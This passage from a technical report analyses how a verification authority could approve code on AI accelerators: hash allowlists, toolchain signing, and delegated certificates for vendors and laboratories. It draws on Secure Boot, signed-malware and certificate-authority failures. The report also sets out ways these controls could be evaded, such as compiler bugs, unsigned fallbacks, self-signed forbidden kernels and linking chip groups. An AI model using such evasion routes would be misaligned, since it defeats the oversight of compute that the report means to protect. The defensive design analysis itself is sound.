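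The usual defence is a version number that can only go up. The guarantee processor would store the highest number so far in memory that the owner could not reset, and reject any list with a lower number. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* describes start-up files that record a version and a "ratchet level" beside each program's hash. The rule can also apply to firmware directly. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who run its confidential mode on Hopper servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

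Operators sometimes have good reason to go back to older firmware, for example when an update makes a server crash. A hash list can allow this because the version number belongs to the list, not the firmware. The newest list can still include last year's firmware if nobody has found a serious flaw in it.

A version number doesn't help if a machine never receives the new list. The authority could put an expiry date on each list, like the renewable licences that Petrie and Aarne suggest. Every machine would then have to get a new list before its current one expires, and a delay at the authority could stop honest users' work.

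### What happened to UEFI Secure Boot

UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts most PCs, shows what can go wrong when an authority revokes code by hash. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the system's two main databases. The allow database usually contains certificates, so a program can run if an accepted signer has signed it. The deny database contains mostly hashes, and the firmware refuses any program listed there even if its signature is valid. Only someone with a special key can change either database.

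In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, a program that starts many Linux systems. Many organisations had signed their own builds of GRUB, often in several versions, and every build had a different hash. Debian's *SBAT.md*, a design document for a better system, records that the response added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to the deny database on ordinary PCs. These took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a PC typically has for this purpose, and earlier revocations could bring the total to almost 15. The document also describes many months of planning and testing, and says upgrades might continue for years.

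Malware called BlackLotus caused a bigger shortage. It got past Secure Boot by replacing the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows, with an older version that still had a known flaw. The vulnerable versions spanned more than ten years of releases, and Microsoft concluded that it could not block them all with the deny database alone. It listed a few of the oldest boot managers by hash and blocked the rest with a signed policy that newer boot managers enforce. A version number in the firmware prevents anyone from restoring an older policy.

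The Linux developers and Microsoft also created Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes versions instead of files. Each program contains its name and a generation number, both covered by its signature. The developers raise the number when they fix a serious flaw, and the PC stores the lowest number it will accept. In an example from *SBAT.md*, GRUB is at generation 3 when someone discloses a flaw. Every vendor releases a repaired build marked 4, and an update then raises the minimum on each PC from 3 to 4. This blocks every older build that has a generation number, however many there are, without increasing the amount of stored data.

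If one vendor's fix is faulty, its product can have a separate minimum, so other vendors don't have to release their builds again.

Revoking versions has also caused problems. In August 2024 Microsoft raised the minimum security version for GRUB through a Windows update, and some computers with both Windows and Linux could no longer start Linux. Matthew Garrett blames both Microsoft, which sent the update to computers it had meant to leave out, and several Linux distributions, which had not released GRUB builds that met the new minimum.

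Old programs can also bypass generation numbers. Shim, a small program that Microsoft signs, starts first on many Linux computers and then checks GRUB. Shim versions before 15.3 ignore generation numbers. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, by the security company ESET, describes 11 shims, all version 0.9 or older, that Microsoft had signed and most PCs still trusted. An attacker could copy one onto a PC that had never used it. ESET reported them on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them by hash on 9 June. The certificate behind their signatures expired that month, but Secure Boot ignores expiry dates when it checks a signature.

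A pure allowlist would avoid the shortage of space, because revoking a file makes the list shorter. Suppose someone found a flaw in code shared by all 13,646 FlashInfer files that Gai counted for one Blackwell target. A deny list would need 437 kilobytes for their hashes, more than 13 times the space a typical PC has for one. It would have about 30 times as many entries as the whole Secure Boot deny list for ordinary PCs, which had 431 in March 2026 according to a count by mihi (2026), a commenter on Microsoft's community site. An authority with an allowlist would only have to delete the 13,646 entries.

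The authority would still have to find those entries, so it should record the source version and compiler used to build each listed file. It would also need approved replacements before it deleted any entries, or the jobs that used those kernels would stop.

### Recompiled files and automatic lists

The main objection to listing hashes is that any recompilation needs a new entry, even if the source has not changed. The guarantee processor cannot distinguish a harmless rebuild from an attack, because in both cases it has only an unknown hash to check.

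Systems that monitor ordinary computers in this way have the same difficulty. Keylime, an open-source tool, compares the hashes of files on a machine with a list of expected values. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected operating-system updates made Keylime raise false alarms. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes poor support for updates as a major obstacle to using such checks in production, since security patches may arrive often and be installed automatically.

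Supporters of hash lists can reply that nobody has to write the entries by hand. NVIDIA's build tools list every vision program they compile, and its firmware builds produce their own manifests. Keylime has a tool that creates a list from a software package repository. A build that produced 13,646 kernel files could hash each one along the way with very little extra work.

This reply solves the clerical problem but gives up the design's main advantage. If a program adds the hashes and nobody examines the files, an entry shows only that the file passed through that program, so the authority has to trust the program. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* mentions a compromised mirror (a copy of a software repository) that gave an attacker remote access by distributing a vulnerable program. A tool that built its list from that mirror would have approved the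 program.

How much this matters depends on who runs the generator. If a developer's own build system adds the entries, the developer is in effect approving its own code. If the authority builds the files from source that it has reviewed, it needs to trust only its reviewers and its build tools. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a small-scale version of this for its own build system. A user rebuilds the system's image from public source, checks that its measurement matches the published one, and only then adds it to an allowlist. An authority could do the same for kernels if developers let it see the source.

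An automatic list is still a useful record of which files the authority approved. It lets the authority revoke approval of one bad file without revoking it for everything else from the same build system. If the list is public, a developer may also notice an entry for a file it never built.

### Where a hash list would work

A hash list works best for firmware. A server like the DGX B200 gets only around 20 new firmware images a year, so reviewers could examine each one before listing it, and NVIDIA already generates reference values for some of them. Waiting a few weeks for approval would usually do limited harm because operators seldom install firmware updates, but urgent security fixes would need faster approval.

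Stable production libraries are the other good candidate. A company that serves one model can keep the same software for months, and its list can be as short as the roughly 850 files for Llama 2 on an H100. The company could submit those files as a batch, remove the unused code from its libraries, and submit another batch when it upgraded. Many of the files would be variants of the same source, so reviewers would not have to read 850 separate programs, but they would need a reliable way to connect each file to its source.

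Listing approved hashes suits research poorly, because every kernel that a compiler generates at run time, and every candidate kernel that an AI agent tries and discards, would need its own entry before it could run. The authority would have to add those entries automatically, exempt some machines from the check, or approve something other than individual files.

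## Signing whatever an approved toolchain builds

The authority could approve the tools that make files instead of approving each file. Under this approach, called toolchain signing, it would examine a few compilers and build recipes (the scripts and settings that turn source code into kernels). An automatic service would then sign everything those tools produced, so no file would need its own entry on a list.

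This approach would help most when kernels are numerous or change often, which hash lists handle worst. If a new compiler version changed all 96 variants of an attention kernel, the developer would rebuild them and get 96 signed files back. An ordinary processor can compute thousands of signatures a second, so signing the 13,646 FlashInfer files for one Blackwell target would add only a few seconds to the build. An AI agent could get each candidate kernel signed as soon as it compiled, as could a program that generates kernels at runtime.

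The authority would have few tools to examine, but more than one per manufacturer. According to NVIDIA's *NVCC*, the NVCC compiler compiles code in advance, while another compiler, NVRTC, compiles it during a run. The driver's PTX translator is a third tool, and many developers also use Triton or PyTorch's Inductor.

### One build, from commit to loading

Nobody has connected such a signing service to a guarantee processor, but researchers have built most of the parts. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that compiles software inside a trusted execution environment and produces signed evidence of its inputs and outputs. The table shows how the steps would work for an engineer at an AI laboratory who has changed one line of a kernel. The last two steps are hypothetical.

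| Step | What happens | What the authority has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The engineer saves the change in the laboratory's code repository, which gives this version of the source a hash | Nothing yet, since the hash only identifies the source |
| Start | A server starts a new virtual machine in protected hardware, from a public image that contains the approved compiler, and the hardware measures the image | The chip maker's hardware and firmware, and the authority's list of approved images |
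| Fetch | A small observer program opens a sandbox (a sealed-off area), downloads the source into it and records the source's hash before any build script runs | The observer program |
| Compile | The laboratory's scripts run the compiler inside the sandbox | The compiler, and the sandbox that keeps the scripts away from the observer |
| Attest | The observer receives the hash of the compiled file, and the hardware signs a statement linking the image, the source and the file | The hardware's signing key |
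| Sign | A signing service checks the statement against the authority's list and signs the kernel | The service and its private key |
| Load | The guarantee processor checks the signature and lets the kernel load | The guarantee processor |

The sandbox matters because a build script can run any command its author likes. The hardware measures the virtual machine only at startup, so without a sandbox, a script could change the observer's record of the source and the hardware would still sign the result.

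With the signing service, the guarantee processor has to check only one kind of signature. But anyone who stole the service's key could sign any kernel, a risk that hash lists avoid. Kettle, the build system that Arko and Asad describe, has no separate key to steal. It writes a document recording every input and output, and the CPU's security processor includes the document's hash in its own signed report. A guarantee processor could check these reports directly, but it would then need each CPU maker's certificates and an up-to-date list of approved images.

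A harder problem is that the laboratory has the build machine. Kettle's design does not cover an owner who opens the machine and probes the processor or memory. Hugenroth and colleagues consider attackers with physical access but assume nobody can forge the hardware's statements. An authority that expected laboratories or states to attack their own chips couldn't assume that. It would have to put the build machines in tamper-proof enclosures, like the guarantee processors, or keep them somewhere the laboratory does not control.

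### Three ways to prove where a kernel came from

In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and added malicious code to its updates. The code in the company's repository stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. An authority that relied on source code would need proof that each kernel was built from that source.

The oldest method is the reproducible build. If the same source, compiler and settings always produce the same bytes, anyone with those inputs can repeat the build and compare hashes. This needs no special hardware, but it is difficult because compilers and packaging tools often insert timestamps or folder names, or add files in a varying order. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Linux distribution Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. About 2 per cent of the packages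 in its 2023 release still could not be reproduced.

In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a user reports compiling the same file twice with the CUDA 12.6 compiler and getting two different hashes. The file used anonymous namespaces, a C++ feature that keeps names private to one file, and the compiler generated a new internal name each time. The build was deterministic without them. The test file contained no kernel, so the report does not show that GPU machine code would differ. An authority that hashed only the machine code might avoid the problem.

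*Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) points out that matching hashes show only that two builds gave the same output, not what happened during either build. If both builders use the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same corrupted kernel.

Attested builds use evidence from protected hardware instead of a second build. Hugenroth and colleagues tested their system on eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. They did not need to change Clang's source code or build scripts. Building everything took 82 minutes on an ordinary server and 94 minutes in protected hardware, an increase of 14 per cent. With a stricter sandbox it took 134 minutes. Clang's build time alone rose from 54 minutes to 63, or 79 with the stricter sandbox.

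Starting the protected machine also added about 42 seconds to each build. That hardly matters for Clang, but an agent that tried 1,000 versions of a kernel would wait almost 12 hours for machines to start. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of machines already running, which would remove most of the delay.

All eleven projects were CPU software. Compilers for GPU kernels also run on CPUs, so the method should work for them too, but the overhead for thousands of short kernel builds could be quite different. Arko and Asad give no timings for Kettle.

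Kettle adds a useful way to prove which compiler a laboratory used. It arranges the hashes of the source, libraries and build tools in a Merkle tree, so the laboratory can reveal the compiler's entry without listing its private libraries. Kettle can also build from source code that the machine's operator never sees. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends attested builds to private audits.

Attested and reproducible builds can also be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build on protected hardware from several manufacturers. If the outputs match, a verifier needs to trust only one of the manufacturers and doesn't have to decide which. This might suit rival states that trust different chip makers, but it only works if the build is reproducible.

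Zero-knowledge compilation runs the compiler inside a special virtual machine, which records every step and produces a mathematical proof that it carried them out correctly. This method does not rely on trusted hardware. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, did this with ChibiCC, a C compiler of about 10,000 lines written for teaching. They compiled 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium, and every proof passed. When they altered the compiler, the source or the output, or reused an old proof, the check failed as it should.

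Generating a proof took about 80 seconds for a typical file and over 16 minutes for the slowest. Normal compilation of a typical file took less than a hundredth of a second. Checking a proof took about 49 seconds, far longer than recompiling one of these small files, but checking time grows only slightly with program size, so checking would compare better with recompiling for larger programs. A guarantee processor could not spend 49 seconds on each kernel, but a signing service could check the proof once and then issue an ordinary signature.

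This method is far from working for a GPU compiler. Ron and Monperrus left out files with inline assembly (low-level instructions written directly into the source), which fast GPU kernels often use. ChibiCC's output was also assembly text, which another tool had to turn into machine code. NVCC and Triton build on LLVM, a compiler framework with millions of lines of code, and someone would have to adapt them to the simple processor design that the virtual machine imitates. If the slowdown stayed at about 10,000 times, a kernel that normally compiles in ten seconds would need more than a day. Ron and Monperrus expect such proofs to keep getting faster, but for now attested builds are the only one of the three methods that looks ready for large numbers of kernels.

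### Red Hat's signed Triton kernels

Red Hat has built something close to toolchain signing for GPU kernels. Triton normally compiles a kernel the first time a program needs it and caches the result. On the next run, it loads the cached file without checking whether anyone has changed it. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes an extension that adds a signature check.

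An operator runs the program on a small scale so that Triton generates the kernels, then tests them. The operator copies the kernels that passed the tests to a separate folder and signs them there. In Red Hat's demonstration, Triton loaded a signed kernel without recompiling it. After the developers overwrote part of the cached kernel with random data, the program stopped with an error.

The extension cannot sign kernels during compilation because moving them to the signed folder afterward would invalidate signatures. Triton saves a file alongside each kernel that lists where the kernel's parts are, and moving the kernel means rewriting that file, which breaks any signature already on it. This problem is specific to Triton's cache, and an authority's build service could avoid it by choosing the final location before signing.

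PyTorch and vLLM can skip the check because they keep the kernels Triton compiles in their own caches and load them with their own software. Red Hat's extension can therefore act only the first time, when the framework calls Triton. A guarantee processor at the host interface would not have this weakness, because every kernel has to pass through it, whichever program loads the kernel.

The extension also has an optional fallback. If Triton cannot find a kernel in the signed folder, it can compile a new one and run it unsigned. Red Hat's example has the fallback turned on, which is sensible for an operator who mainly wants to prevent corruption and keep a service running. An authority would have to forbid the fallback, or anyone could run an unapproved kernel by leaving it out of the signed folder.

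Without the fallback, a job would stop whenever it needed a kernel that nobody had prepared. A companion article, Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026), argues against relying only on kernels compiled in advance, because deployment would fail on any hardware without a prebuilt package. Operators might still want to prepare kernels, since the article reports that a stored cache cut the startup time of a Llama 3.1 model on a machine with two AMD GPUs from 112 seconds to 62.

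Triton already collects most of the information a toolchain signature would need. According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache*, Triton labels each cached kernel with a hash of the source, the compiler's version and core files, the GPU type and the compilation options. But the label does not depend on the machine code, so someone could store different code under the correct label. A toolchain signature would have to cover both the inputs and the machine code.

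Red Hat presents these tools as work in development, not as supported products. They show that signing compiled kernels is practical for a willing operator, but a signature doesn't prove which compiler made a kernel, because the operator can sign any file in the cache.

### Why proof of origin is not approval

Even with perfect proof of a kernel's origin, the authority would not know whether to allow it, because an approved compiler will compile unwanted code like any other code. Arko and Asad write that attestation proves "identity, not intent". *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, makes a similar distinction for AI models and adds that a signature alone does not guarantee how well a model performs.

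Suppose the authority approves NVCC and signs everything it compiles. A laboratory planning a forbidden training run could write its kernels in ordinary C++, submit them to the approved service and get signed copies in seconds. The check would block only kernels made another way, such as files edited after compilation, and a laboratory with access to the compiler would seldom need to make such edits.

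Automatic signing would still give the authority a record of the hash of the source behind each kernel. An auditor could later ask the laboratory for that source and use the hash to confirm that it had handed over the right version. If the source turned out to be harmful, the authority could find and block every variant built from it.

### Rules that a compiler could enforce

Supporters can answer this objection by proposing that the authority approve only compilers that enforce a restricted language. The language could forbid inline assembly, require every loop to have a fixed limit, and let a kernel use only the memory it declares at the start. The compiler could then ensure that the kernel stops and does not touch other programs' data.

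Restricting the language is more reliable than trying to analyse every possible program. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Petrie and Aarne mention this limit but say it is unclear how much it matters for accelerator workloads. Those workloads mostly repeat simple mathematical operations, so a restricted language could cover many of them.

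The authority could put the rules in a separate checker instead of the compiler, and run it on the source or the compiled code before signing. Hugenroth and colleagues note that an attested build can also certify the result of a test or an automated analysis. Ron and Monperrus discuss a related approach, proof-carrying code, in which the compiler produces a proof that the machine code follows a safety rule. A smaller program checks the proof, so the authority would not have to trust the whole compiler for that rule.

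These methods could support a claim that a kernel is safe for the machine. Limits on training are harder to enforce, because a compiler that processes one kernel at a time has no more information than a human reviewer about how a program will use that kernel.

A framework that handled the whole job could do more. Petrie and Aarne suggest making developers declare the model's structure in advance, which would make limits on its size easy to check. If the framework also fixed the number and size of every operation, it could add up the total computation. The guarantee processor would still have to ensure that the program ran as declared. It would also have to keep a total across separate runs, or a developer could reset the count by saving the model and starting a new run from it.

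Approved operations can also be harmful in combination. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. It would allow only signed code on the accelerators that handle the most sensitive models, but they warn that current systems cannot stop an attacker from combining approved operations to steal data. One remedy they propose is to allow only fused kernels, which merge several operations into one, after verifying that these cannot leak data alone or together. They acknowledge that this may make the software more complex to implement.

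Some developers write PTX by hand or rearrange machine instructions after compilation, and a strict toolchain would prevent both. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept extra costs of 1 or 2 per cent in typical conditions and 5 per cent to satisfy regulations. Gai cites a 9 per cent speed-up from reordering instructions, and losing that would exceed both figures, although the effect on a complete job could be smaller. The authority could reduce the loss by approving the reordering tool as part of the toolchain, but it would have to examine that tool too.

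New operations are a bigger problem for researchers. Petrie and Aarne suggest a library of predefined operations and argue that it could be fairly small, since Google's TPUs mainly support operations on blocks of numbers, basic arithmetic and a few other functions. A researcher could build many new methods from such a library. But much of the speed of modern kernels comes from merging operations so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory, and a small library would not contain every useful combination. If one were missing, the researcher would have to accept a slower version or ask the authority to add it.

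Declaring a whole computation in advance also rules out some common designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text goes to a few of many specialised parts of the network, which are selected while the model runs. Petrie and Aarne note that a standard fixed declaration cannot describe this. Developers could sometimes reserve a fixed amount of work for each part, but this would waste some computation.

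Thiergart and colleagues avoid some of these burdens by applying the strictest rules only to systems with direct access to sensitive models. AI models could run research experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network. That makes sense for preventing theft, but an authority trying to limit training would have to keep the exempt machines too few or too weak for a laboratory to use in a forbidden run.

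### Compiler flaws and new releases

If an approval depends on the compiler, a flaw in the compiler can undermine every kernel it builds. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* reports fixing a compiler bug, present since CUDA 12.8, that reviewers could not have found by reading a kernel's source alone. It affected kernels in which threads split onto different paths and then split again within those paths. When the threads failed to rejoin properly, the kernel could continue with old or corrupted values and give wrong results.

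NVIDIA does not describe this as a security flaw, but a developer who wanted to evade the rules could look for similar bugs and write source that appeared harmless and compiled into something else. Most compilers are designed for programmers who want their code to work as written, so an authority's compiler would also have to withstand programmers trying to exploit its bugs.

Outsiders would struggle to check for such flaws. NVIDIA does not publish the source of its PTX assembler, so even a kernel written in Triton, which is open source, passes through a closed-source tool before it can run on an NVIDIA GPU. The authority would need NVIDIA to share the source, or would have to rely on testing the assembler's output. AMD's GPU compiler is open source, so checking would be easier for its chips.

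New versions also arrive often. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025) for version 13.0 are dated 7 August 2025, and *CUDA Toolkit 13.1* (2025) followed on 4 December. By December 2026 NVIDIA had reached *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*. The version numbers imply at least eight releases in 16 months, or about six a year. An authority that approved five compilers changing at this rate would have to examine about 30 releases a year. That is similar to the number of new firmware images for one or two server designs, but a compiler is much harder to review than most firmware. Reviewers could concentrate on the changes between versions if the vendor let them see them.

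Delays in approving a compiler would affect everyone who used it. A new generation of chips usually needs a new compiler version, so laboratories might have the chips before they could build approved kernels for them. An authority that couldn't keep up might be tempted to let vetted publishers vouch for their own tools.

A serious compiler flaw would also force the authority to withdraw approvals. If each signature included the compiler's version, the guarantee processor could store the oldest version it would accept, much as SBAT does for start-up programs. Raising that minimum would block every kernel built with the faulty versions, including those the flaw had not affected. Developers could have the replacements signed automatically, but building thousands of variants can take hours. They would also need to test the new kernels before the old ones stopped working, since the repaired compiler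 might change their speed or results.

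## Letting vendors and laboratories sign their own code

The authority could also decide only whom to trust, without taking part in the build. With delegated signing, it gives a vendor or laboratory a certificate, and the holder signs its own kernels or firmware within the certificate's terms. The guarantee processor loads anything a current holder has signed.

There is a strong case for letting vendors and laboratories sign their own code. Chip makers already sign their own firmware, so they have the keys, staff and procedures. The engineers who wrote a kernel usually know more about it than an outside reviewer could learn in a few days. They also wouldn't have to show it to anyone, which avoids the problem Scher and Thiergart raised about access to algorithms. A vendor could release a security fix the day it was ready. The authority would need to examine perhaps dozens of signers instead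 of tens of thousands of files.

If vendors and laboratories signed their own code, the authority would learn almost nothing about it. A signature shows only who is responsible for a file. For everything else, the authority would have to rely on the signer's honesty and on how well it guards its key.

### The chain from authority to release

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, on certain terms. If, for example, the authority accepts NVIDIA as a signer, it signs a certificate for NVIDIA's main key. NVIDIA keeps that key offline and uses it to sign a second certificate, for a release key that signs the files in one version of TensorRT-LLM. Each file comes with its signature and both certificates.

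The guarantee processor stores only the authority's public key. It uses this key to check NVIDIA's certificate, then NVIDIA's key to check the release certificate, then the release key to check the file. At each step it also compares the terms, because a release certificate must not allow more than the certificate above it. The processor can cache certificates it has checked, so after the first of the 1,108 TensorRT-LLM files that Gai found for Hopper, each of the others would need only one signature check.

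The chain also limits the damage if someone steals the release key. NVIDIA could withdraw that key's certificate and sign the files again with a new key, while its other products kept working.

A certificate can carry several kinds of limit, but the guarantee processor cannot check all of them alone.

| Limit | Example | Can the guarantee processor check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of code | Kernels but not firmware | Yes, because they load by different routes |
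| Chips | One chip generation, or listed chips in one data centre | Yes, if it has a reliable identity for its own chip |
| Expiry | Nothing loads after 90 days | Yes, if it has a reliable clock |
| Volume | 100,000 signatures a month | No, because it handles only the files that its own machine loads |

A limit on the type of code could not usefully specify "inference only", because training uses the same matrix multiplication kernels. A limit on the number of signatures would need a counter, either in the device that holds the signing key or in a central log. It would also have to allow for AI agents that generate many candidate kernels. If Meta ran a search of 1,000 steps for each of its 8,000 Triton kernels, it would need signatures for 8 million candidates. The authority might prefer to issue a separate certificate for testing, valid only on a few machines.

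### Hugging Face's kernel publishers

Hugging Face already runs a small delegated system for GPU kernels. A kernel package runs with the same privileges as the Python program that loads it, so a malicious one could do serious harm. In July 2026 Hugging Face described two levels of vetting. Users must apply to publish kernels, and the company considers each request individually. Some organisations also have trusted publisher status, meaning the community trusts them to act in good faith. The company's software loads kernels only from trusted publishers unless the user sets the trust_remote_code option.

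Hugging Face added signatures in case someone steals a trusted publisher's account and uploads a malicious kernel. It uses Sigstore, an open-source signing project, to create short-lived private keys, so a leaked key is usually useless. Checking a signature also confirms that it came from a trusted workflow (a scripted build job) in a trusted GitHub repository. Publishers largely avoid having to guard a key for years, but they now have to guard the workflow, because an attacker who could change the source code or the build script might still get a valid signature.

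The software did not yet check signatures when it loaded a kernel. Users could run a separate command to verify a kernel's signature, and Hugging Face wanted more testing before making the check automatic. Until then, an attacker who got into a publisher's account could still get a malicious kernel to users who had not run the command.

The project is good evidence that publishers will accept vetting and that a build service can sign kernels without long-lived keys. It is less useful for deciding whom an authority should admit, since Hugging Face's account gives no criteria for either level. Publishers also share the vetting's aim of keeping out malware, and they might be less cooperative if the authority wanted to limit their own training runs.

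### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

Windows drivers show how vetting can fail on a larger scale. Drivers run with the operating system's full privileges, and since 2016 Windows has generally required new ones to have Microsoft's signature. To get the signature, a developer registers a company, proves the company's identity and submits the driver. On the quickest route, attestation signing, the developer vouches for its own testing and Microsoft signs without asking for the results.

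In October 2022 the security companies SentinelOne, Mandiant and Sophos told Microsoft that attackers were using drivers it had signed. In an advisory on 13 December 2022, Microsoft blamed several developer accounts, which it had suspended. The problem went beyond those accounts, and in July 2023 Sophos reported finding 133 malicious drivers, 100 of them signed through Microsoft's hardware programme. Many were designed to shut down security software.

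Microsoft had checked the developers' identities, but a company with a verified identity can still submit malware. An authority for accelerators would have an easier job at first, because most of its signers would be well-known firms. It could not fairly exclude start-ups and university groups forever, and once it admitted them, it would face the same problem as Microsoft.

Suspending an account also did not stop the drivers already in circulation. They carried Microsoft's signature, as legitimate drivers did, so Microsoft had to issue updates that blocked the bad ones. Delegated certificates are better in this respect because each laboratory would sign with its own key, and the authority could revoke one key without affecting the others.

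### The certificates stolen from NVIDIA

In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and stole employee credentials and company files. The files it leaked included two code-signing certificates with their private keys. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but within days researchers found malware signed with them. Windows could still load drivers signed with these keys because it made an exception for certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015.

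Microsoft sensibly made the exception to keep many old devices working, but it left the expiry dates useless against a thief. An authority would have to decide whether an expired certificate only stops new signatures or also stops old code from loading. If old code can still load, the guarantee processor needs independent proof of when the holder signed it, because a thief can write any date into a forged signature.

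The keys should also have been stored in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without ever releasing its private key. The stolen files would then not have included the keys. An intruder could still use the module to sign something, so the signer also needs to control who can request signatures.

Lapsus$ attacked NVIDIA partly to lift a limit on what its chips could compute. It demanded that the company remove a restriction that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. The stolen certificates were for Windows software, and no public evidence shows that the group obtained the keys for GPU firmware. But limits on AI training would give governments a similar reason to attack chip makers.

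### Browsers and Symantec

Removing a large signer can take longer than discovering its mistakes. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities, companies that confirm which public key belongs to which website. In March 2017 Google's Chrome team reported that an inquiry into 127 suspect certificates from Symantec had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations trigger the issuing of certificates, and Google concluded that Symantec had not supervised them properly. Symantec disputed Google's account and said only the original 127 certificates were wrong.

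Google could not drop Symantec all at once, because Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates two years earlier. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, 19 months after Google's announcement. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which offered customers replacements. That October, Mozilla postponed the last stage in Firefox because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates.

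The supply of accelerator kernels is even more concentrated. An authority that withdrew FlashInfer's certificate would block most of the files in Gai's collection at once. Withdrawing NVIDIA's firmware certificate would be worse, because no other company can supply firmware that its chips will accept. NVIDIA would know this, so threatening to withdraw it would do little to deter the company.

The authority could allow smaller penalties by issuing each vendor a separate certificate for each product and chip generation. It could also require certificate holders to get permission before letting anyone else use their signing systems, since the dispute centred on Symantec's outside partners.

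### Public logs and audits

Google had caught Symantec once before, in September 2015, when it noticed that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. The certificate appeared in a public log, part of a scheme called Certificate Transparency. Symantec later found 164 more unauthorised certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

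A log of this kind is a Merkle tree that only grows. The operator publishes each new root hash with a proof that the tree still contains all earlier entries. For kernels, each entry could record the file's hash, the signer and the certificate. If the guarantee processor refused any file without proof of a log entry, someone with a stolen key would have to log a malicious kernel before it could run. The key's owner could watch the log for entries it had not made.

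Logging addresses a difficulty that Petrie and Aarne raise. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but proving that the party did not approve another one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its private key. With a compulsory log, a party could still sign code secretly, but that code would not load.

The log's operator could show the chips one version of the log and auditors another. To prevent this, several independent parties could sign each root after confirming that it extends the last one they signed. The guarantee processor would accept only roots with enough of these signatures.

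Auditors would still have to visit the signers. They could check that private keys stay in hardware security modules, that no employee can sign alone, and that log entries match the company's build records. Audits alone are a weak safeguard, though. Browsers expected certificate authorities to have regular audits, but Symantec's problems still went on for years.

### Approval by three parties out of five

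A single stolen or misused key would do less harm if the device required several signatures. Petrie and Aarne's algorithm for updates to the guarantee processor accepts a file after k of n listed parties have signed it. The same algorithm could also govern who receives a certificate.

Suppose a device requires valid signatures from three of five approvers, A, B, C, D and E. A file arrives with six signatures. The first is valid and from A, so the count is one. The device skips the second because it is also from A. The third is from F, who is not on the list, so it doesn't count. The fourth is valid and from B, which brings the count to two. The fifth fails because C made it for a different file. The sixth is valid and from D, so the count reaches three and the device accepts the file.

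A thief would need three of the five keys. If each key had an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least three would be about 1 in 100,000. The thefts would not be independent if all five approvers bought the same hardware security module or used the same signature algorithm.

The arrangement also works when some approvers are absent. If each approver failed to respond 5 per cent of the time, a system that needed all five would stall in 23 per cent of cases, but a 3-of-5 system would stall in about 0.1 per cent. Any three approvers could still block a file by refusing to sign. In general, blocking a file in a k-of-n system takes n − k + 1 refusals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number as n − k, which is one too few.

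Nobody could collect three outside signatures for each of thousands of kernels. The approvers would more plausibly sign the certificates that let vendors and laboratories sign their own code, along with the list of certificates they had withdrawn. They might also countersign firmware after outside reviewers had examined it, since firmware has few releases.

### Laboratories that sign the code meant to restrain them

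A laboratory with a certificate can sign a kernel for a forbidden training run as easily as any other kernel. It would be using its certificate as the system allows, whereas stolen keys and bad vetting are failures of the system.

Supporters can argue that signing makes a laboratory accountable. Its signature on a forbidden kernel would be hard to deny later, and it could lose its certificate and therefore the use of its chips. This may be enough for a domestic regulator, which can also impose fines and question staff, but it is less convincing between states. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one training run might accept losing the certificate afterwards. Many of the kernels in that run would also be ordinary and look innocent.

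Chip vendors have a weaker motive to cheat than laboratories do, because they don't usually train the largest models. But they want to sell chips, and their home governments may be able to pressure them. A rival state would have little reason to trust a signature from a company under another state's control.

The limit on how many chips a certificate covers could restrain a laboratory more than the signature does. Suppose a certificate for experimental code is valid on only eight H100s, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would take about five weeks to reach 10^22 operations, the monitoring threshold that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, and about ten years to reach their prohibition threshold of 10^24. A laboratory could then sign experimental kernels freely with little danger of a large run. The authority would still have to stop the laboratory from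 linking many such groups of chips, which requires control over the network as well as the code.

### Authorities that withhold signatures

The authority could also abuse its position by refusing to renew a rival's certificate, or by delaying renewal until the rival's data centres stopped working. Aarne and Petrie discuss the same danger for updates to the guarantee processor. They suggest having major states or blocs act as approvers and requiring all of them to sign each new set of rules. This would stop a majority from, for example, passing a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state.

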